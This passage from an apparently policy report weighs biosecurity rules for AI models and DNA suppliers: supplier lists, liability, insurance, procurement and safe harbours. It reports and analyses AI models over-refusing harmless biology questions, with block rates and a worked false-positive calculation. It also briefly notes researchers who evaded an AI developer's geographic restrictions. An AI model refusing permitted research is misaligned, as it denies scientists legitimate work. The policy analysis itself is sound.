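The names of suppliers are the most difficult case, because researchers need a public list of Adherent Suppliers to follow NSTM-6, but the same list shows attackers which companies the government has not certified. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) include "strategic ambiguity" among their goals for 2030, meaning that attackers should not easily be able to find suppliers that might let an order through. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

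Ambiguity about which suppliers screen can matter. In the earlier calculation, screening by 80% of suppliers could cut the chance of success to 44% for an attacker who picked suppliers at random, but an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would succeed every time. The official list makes an attacker's search shorter, but it won't show exactly which suppliers to use, because some unlisted companies will screen voluntarily and others may sell nothing that an attacker could use.

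Hiding the list would not solve this, since hundreds of universities need it. The problem arises mainly because NSTM-6 allows uncertified suppliers to keep selling to private customers. If every company selling to Americans had to screen, as S. 3741 proposes, a public list of compliant suppliers would reveal much less, at least about the American market. Officials would still need to be careful when a company failed a test. They could stop it from shipping the kinds of orders it had missed and announce the failure once it had fixed the problem.

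## The costs of a mandate, and liability and insurance as alternatives

Screening a DNA order costs a supplier about £1 on average. Safeguards on AI models cost more, and they also hinder people who have done nothing wrong, such as biologists whose questions they block.

### Refused research

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Opus 5, a less capable model, answered the blocked questions instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company would otherwise have held the model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes the result as "a flood of false positives".

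An update that August cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, test results and classroom biology now get through. But Fable 5 still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic accepts that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The company points out that harmless and harmful work can look alike. Making live vaccines requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

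Drug researchers may lose a lot if safeguards keep them from using more capable models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports on Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for approved users. When Mythos designed proteins to bind to 12 targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs, nearly half of the designs worked in the laboratory, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. In August, Anthropic was offering scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists could use only its weaker Opus models. How much researchers lose without access to Mythos depends on how well the Opus models do the same job.

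OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. In tests with harmless questions, GPT-6 Astra blocked about 5% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked nearly a quarter. An ordinary biologist, who asks less about dangerous subjects, would probably get fewer refusals than in these tests, and a virologist might get more.

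#### Why most blocked requests are innocent

As with DNA orders, even an accurate filter blocks mostly honest people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

$$0.95 \times 100 = 95 \qquad\qquad 0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 9{,}999$$

The filter blocks about 105 legitimate requests for each malicious one. If each wrongly blocked request wastes $50 of a biologist's time, the total cost is about $500,000, or $5,300 for each malicious request stopped. The filter may still be worth having at that price if even a few of the malicious requests would have helped an attack, but it is expensive if they all came from people who would never have got near a laboratory.

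Making the filter stricter has diminishing returns. If the company caught 99% of malicious requests by wrongly blocking 2% of legitimate ones, it would stop four more malicious requests and block another 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 2,500 for each additional malicious request stopped.

A badly designed mandate could push companies to block harmless requests. If the law fined a company for every dangerous answer but not for wrongful refusals, the safest legal choice would be to block nearly all biology, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for its own reasons. A law could prevent this by also limiting the share of harmless requests a company may block. GovAI's proposed standard would have companies report that share.

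#### Trusted access

Companies can also reduce this cost by checking who the user is. *Know Your Scientist*, a February 2026 paper, argues that current systems cannot reliably tell whether a biological output is dangerous, so a developer should ask whether it trusts the user. The paper models this approach on the anti-money-laundering rules that banks follow.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* shows what such a check involves. It asks an organisation to:

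- prove its identity, and the applicant's authority to apply on its behalf;
- describe research that fits the institution's mission;
- have a misconduct policy, a way to report concerns and controls on insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access;
- name a person to oversee use of the programme;
- tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse.

OpenAI is stricter about the specialised life-sciences model it launched in April. It reserves the model for selected business customers working to improve human health, with strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic developed its own scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government. Only American organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model at its release.

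In the example above, suppose that approved researchers send 80% of the wrongly blocked requests and a looser filter lets all of these through. Wrongful blocks would fall from 9,999 to about 2,000. The remainder would come disproportionately from people who cannot easily pass the checks, such as students, independent scientists, small start-ups and researchers in countries that the programme doesn't cover. Researchers at a large university would find the checks easier because the university already has a misconduct policy and somebody to put in charge.

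Vetting also cannot reveal what an approved scientist intends. Tom's Guide, citing the *New York Times*, reports in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that Anthropic cut off several researchers this year because their work looked like bioweapons research, though it did not know their aims. They had got round Anthropic's geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. This behaviour probably revealed more about their intent than the biology did, which is a good argument for monitoring approved users as well as vetting them.

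In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Steph Guerra of RAND says that tiered access could also let legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. Biologists are used to sharing data freely, so even a well-run system would slow some of them down. A mandate could limit the delay by requiring companies to decide on applications within a fixed time and to hear appeals.

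### How earlier American rules worked

The other common objections apply to regulation in general, so older industries offer better evidence than AI does. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares American schemes for protecting dangerous sites and sensitive data. Most are legal duties or conditions of government work, but the payment card industry runs its own scheme.

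| Scheme | Who must comply | What helped | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards | Sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals | 18 security goals that each site could meet in its own way, with government review of its plan | Officials left cybersecurity guidance unchanged for over a decade; the legal authority lapsed in 2023 |
| Electric grid standards | Large power producers and grid operators | In 2005 Congress let the industry body penalise companies | Some companies had not followed the earlier voluntary standards |
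| Nuclear regulation | Operators of nuclear power plants | The regulator can revoke a licence, and concentrates inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems | The case study names no particular failure |
| National Industrial Security Program | Contractors with classified information | Clear, detailed rules; a breach can end a firm's classified work | Small firms struggle with the cost |
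| Defence cybersecurity clause | Contractors with sensitive defence information | Many contractors now need an outside assessment | Contractors had certified themselves without having basic controls |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that federal agencies use | Three tiers of requirements; officials can withdraw approval | Delays led some agencies to use unapproved services |
| HIPAA, the health privacy law | Over a million health care providers, insurers and related bodies | Free guidance, and a public list of large breaches | Self-assessment concealed widespread non-compliance |
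| Payment card standard | Merchants, banks and payment processors | Detailed common rules, with alternatives for firms that can show equal security | Some scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so insecure firms got certificates |

Self-certification failed in the two schemes that relied on it heavily, which covered health care organisations and defence contractors. When officials began auditing health care organisations, they found that many lacked basic protection for electronic records. Audits in 2019 found that some defence contractors didn't use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. California's SB 53 also relies largely on self-reporting by AI developers.

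Audits need staff, however. The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. The EU's AI Office also has a small evaluation unit, but it oversees far fewer companies. A regulator could inspect every leading AI developer each year, which nobody could do for a million health care organizations.

Regulators in these schemes seldom punished anyone. They usually gave companies time to correct faults and reserved penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations. A regulator of biological safeguards would also need a way to limit a model's use while a safeguard is being repaired, because an attacker needs only a short gap in protection.

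Mitch and colleagues could not establish which scheme produced the best security, because little data on companies' security is public. Their cases also concern keeping intruders away from sites and records, so the cases are a better guide to protecting model weights than to deciding which questions a chatbot should answer.

### Compliance costs

Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. Many firms with fewer than 50 employees told the US government that its rules for classified work and defence cybersecurity were a serious barrier. They had no security team and had to keep paying for upgrades, assessments and training after the initial expense, and some gave up defence work.

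This objection is well supported, but it mostly concerns the cost of paperwork and staff. Regulators can reduce those costs with templates, free training and shared testing services, as several of the schemes in the table do. They can also vary the requirements by risk. FedRAMP, for example, has stricter requirements for a cloud service holding law-enforcement records than for one holding trivial data. Exempting small firms, as current AI laws do, is simpler but leaves their models without the safeguard.

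The cost of the safeguard itself is harder to reduce. A classifier has to process every conversation, so its computing cost rises with use, which puts a small company at less of a disadvantage than a fixed cost would. The agencies that regulate chemical sites and nuclear plants had to estimate the cost of new duties before imposing them. A similar estimate for AI should include biologists' lost time as well as developers' spending.

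### Rules that fall behind

A rule written for today's technology can become outdated once legislators turn to other matters, even if its wording is flexible. The chemical-site scheme set 18 goals and let each site choose how to meet them, but by 2020 the cybersecurity guidance explaining those goals was more than ten years old, and some sites no longer found it relevant. Congress later let the scheme lapse.

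Leaving the details to an agency, as the Senate's DNA screening bill would, works only if the agency revises them. Revision matters more for AI than for chemicals because tests of AI models go out of date much faster. A law could give each technical requirement an expiry date, so that officials have to renew or replace it, but the chemical scheme shows the risk of putting such a date on the entire law. If officials miss the date for a test, developers should have to keep using the old test until a replacement is ready.

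### Doing the minimum

Once a law names a safeguard, a company may install it and stop thinking about the danger. Security specialists told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules encourage this "check-the-box" attitude. Mitch and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a university that stores hazardous chemicals in one building. A rule requiring a fence might force the university to enclose much of an open campus, when controlling entry to that building would work better.

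An AI law that required "a biological classifier" would be satisfied by a useless classifier as well as a good one. A law that required a developer's safeguards to withstand a set amount of expert attack would be harder to satisfy with a token effort. But companies may use the freedom of flexible rules to spend less, and an inspector has to judge whether each company's plan is good enough. Small health care providers also struggled to carry out the risk assessments that HIPAA's flexible approach required.

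Several of the American schemes prescribe some measures and leave others to the discretion of those they regulate. A biosecurity mandate could do the same by requiring basic steps, such as logging, retesting after every major change and checking the identity of trusted users, while letting the developer decide how to defeat jailbreaks.

A more worrying possibility is that companies now doing more than a mandate would require would reduce their safeguards to the legal minimum. Competition already gives them a reason to do this, and a mandate would give them an excuse. But it would also prevent their least careful competitors from going below that minimum, which should make the extra safeguards somewhat easier to keep.

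### Regulatory capture

A regulated company may gain or lose millions from one clause of a rule, while each member of the public has very little at stake. The company therefore sends lawyers and engineers to every consultation, which most other people don't know is happening. The regulator also needs the company's technical knowledge. Even without corruption, the rule can end up close to what the industry wanted, which could mean a weak rule or one that burdens competitors. Sacks alleged that Amodei's plan would burden competitors in this way.

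In the electricity industry, a 2019 government review found that the cybersecurity standards written by the grid's industry body did not fully cover the practices that a leading standards organisation recommends. Yet the same body had asked Congress for power over its members when some would not follow voluntary standards. Industry involvement gave the government workable rules to enforce, but they were probably less strict than they should have been.

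Publishing draft rules and the companies' comments on them would help reduce the risk of regulatory capture, as would paying for scientists who work only for the regulator. But that risk is a poor argument for relying on pledges instead, since companies write their pledges entirely themselves.

### Liability

Some of these objections are weaker if the law makes developers pay for the harm they cause instead of prescribing safeguards. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to look for the cheapest effective precautions, including ones no regulator has thought of.

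Under ordinary negligence law, victims generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. It is uncertain what counts as reasonable care in a young industry, but published safety policies, test reports and competitors' practices would help a court decide. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that careful developers should document their work thoroughly, because openness reduced the legal exposure of responsible companies in aviation, nuclear energy and other fields. A developer's lawyers might disagree, since a test that reveals a danger is also evidence that the company knew about it.

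Under strict liability, a company pays for harm caused by its activity, however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would apply this rule to frontier AI development by classifying it as an "ultra-hazardous activity". According to the institute's summary (2026), the threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In earlier recommendations to the Senate, the institute proposed an intermediate rule for some harms, under which a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer proved otherwise.

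The advocacy group complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms. Under OpenAI's trusted-access terms, for example, an organisation must cover OpenAI's resulting costs if somebody uses the organisation's access in breach of the terms and a third party is hurt. A university could therefore have to pay for what one rogue researcher did. It has some control over its researchers, but it cannot test or repair the model.

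#### Why liability deters poorly here

A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so any harm beyond that point costs it nothing extra. Lawyers and economists call this being judgment-proof. Let *Δp* be the amount by which a safeguard reduces the yearly chance of an epidemic, *c* the chance that victims can prove the company's model caused it, *D* the damage and *A* the company's assets. The safeguard then saves the company

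$$\Delta p \times c \times \min(D, A)$$

in expected damages each year. The following numbers are invented. An epidemic would do $10 trillion of damage, and a safeguard that costs $300 million a year would reduce its yearly chance by 0.05 percentage points.

| Who benefits | Assets | Chance of proving causation | Yearly value of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | – | – | $5 billion |
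| Large developer | $500 billion | 100% | $250 million |
| Large developer | $500 billion | 20% | $50 million |
| Small developer | $5 billion | 20% | $500,000 |

The safeguard's value to society is almost 17 times its cost, but neither developer would buy it solely to avoid lawsuits. Larger damages awards would not change this, because each developer's assets already limit what it can pay. Strict liability could change it only by making cases easier to win. The incentive is weaker for the small developer, even if its model is just as dangerous.

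Causation would be very hard to prove. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* describes a project in which one company supplies the AI model, another makes the biological material and a third runs the experiment, so none of them sees all of it. An outbreak can spread to countries where none of these companies operates, and investigators may take a long time to trace its cause. After a deliberate attack, the developer would also argue that the attacker is to blame and could have got the same help from another model. If the attacker used a downloaded model, there may be no record of the conversation.

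Better forensic science would strengthen liability as well as criminal investigation. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a national system for determining where an outbreak began, whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate, and whether AI designed the pathogen. Such a system could raise *c* in the formula but would not change *A*.

Liability works better for smaller, traceable harms. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit over a teenager's death. British Columbia's case against OpenAI is closer to biological misuse. It concerns the company's alleged failure to tell the police about threats made on its platform before a mass shooting. If courts decide that developers must act on such warnings, companies will have a reason to improve how they monitor and report all dangerous users.

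### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance, as many places require of drivers. Victims would then have money to claim even if the developer went bankrupt. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers' safeguards, and could charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. A developer with full cover might become less careful, so the policy should require it to pay part of any loss.

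The sums available would still be small compared with the damage from an epidemic. Cover of $10 billion would be enormous for a single company, but it would pay for only 0.1% of the damage in the example. The Future of Life Institute's bill says that victims and the businesses that use AI models cannot absorb or insure catastrophic losses. Developers probably cannot either.

Insurers would also struggle to set a price. A premium has to cover at least the chance of a claim multiplied by the amount paid. If an insurer thinks the yearly chance of paying out $10 billion is between 0.01% and 1%, the minimum premium could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. Car insurers can narrow such a range because they see thousands of crashes a year, but no one has yet made a claim for an epidemic started with AI. Car crashes also happen more or less independently, while one pathogen could cause losses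 on health, life and business policies around the world in the same month. Those losses could bankrupt an insurer that had treated the policies as separate risks.

To offer cover at a sensible price, insurers would need:

- legal clarity about which company pays when several contributed, in which country's courts, and whether a policy covers deliberate attacks;
- test results that let them compare one developer's safeguards with another's;
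- reports of failures that caused no harm, such as a broken classifier or a stolen but unused model;
- a cap on what they could have to pay, with the government probably bearing losses above it.

Through common tests and wider incident reporting, regulation could supply most of the information insurers need to price biosecurity risk. Compulsory insurance would therefore work better as a supplement to a safeguard mandate than as a substitute. If a legislature required insurance before insurers were willing to sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban on frontier models.

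### Government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy from developers that lack certain safeguards. SecureBio proposes that the US government require independent biological tests of any model it buys or deploys. Officials could probably impose such a requirement sooner than Congress could pass a general mandate, and a developer that disliked the terms could choose not to sell to the government.

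That freedom also limits the effect. Mitch and colleagues rate a purchasing scheme for AI security as medium on security, likely compliance and limiting the burden on industry. If officials require too much, developers may stop selling to them. If officials approve suppliers too slowly, agencies may bypass the scheme, as some did with FedRAMP. The scheme also gives no incentive to a foreign company that gives its model away, because it has no federal contract to lose.

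A developer could sell the government a well-guarded model and offer the public a version with weaker safeguards. To reduce biological misuse, the government's contract has to require safeguards on the company's public models too, because an attacker is unlikely to have a government account.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claims if it meets a recognised standard. SecureBio proposes giving this protection to developers that submit their models for testing and deal with the risks testers find. The protection would ease lawyers' worry that looking for danger creates evidence against the company. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose combining safe harbours with binding safety requirements, tax credits, preference in government purchasing and early access to federal test facilities.

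Protection from lawsuits is worth only as much as the lawsuits would have cost. Suppose that the large developer in the earlier example faces a 0.1% yearly chance of contributing to an epidemic, and victims have a 20% chance of proving it. Its expected damages are

$$0.001 \times 0.2 \times \$500\ \text{billion} = \$100\ \text{million}$$

a year. A complete safe harbour would not persuade it to spend $300 million on a safeguard, though it could easily justify a $40 million testing programme. The offer is worth almost nothing to the small developer, which would expect to pay only $1 million a year.

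A safe harbour may also leave victims uncompensated if a company met the standard and its model still helped an attacker. If the standard is weak or outdated, the law would protect a company that knew its safeguards were inadequate. Legislators could limit the protection to negligence claims, withdraw it from any company that hid a test result or failed to fix a known fault, and make it expire unless the regulator renews the standard. These limits would make the safe harbour less attractive to developers, but without them it could leave the public worse off than ordinary negligence law would.
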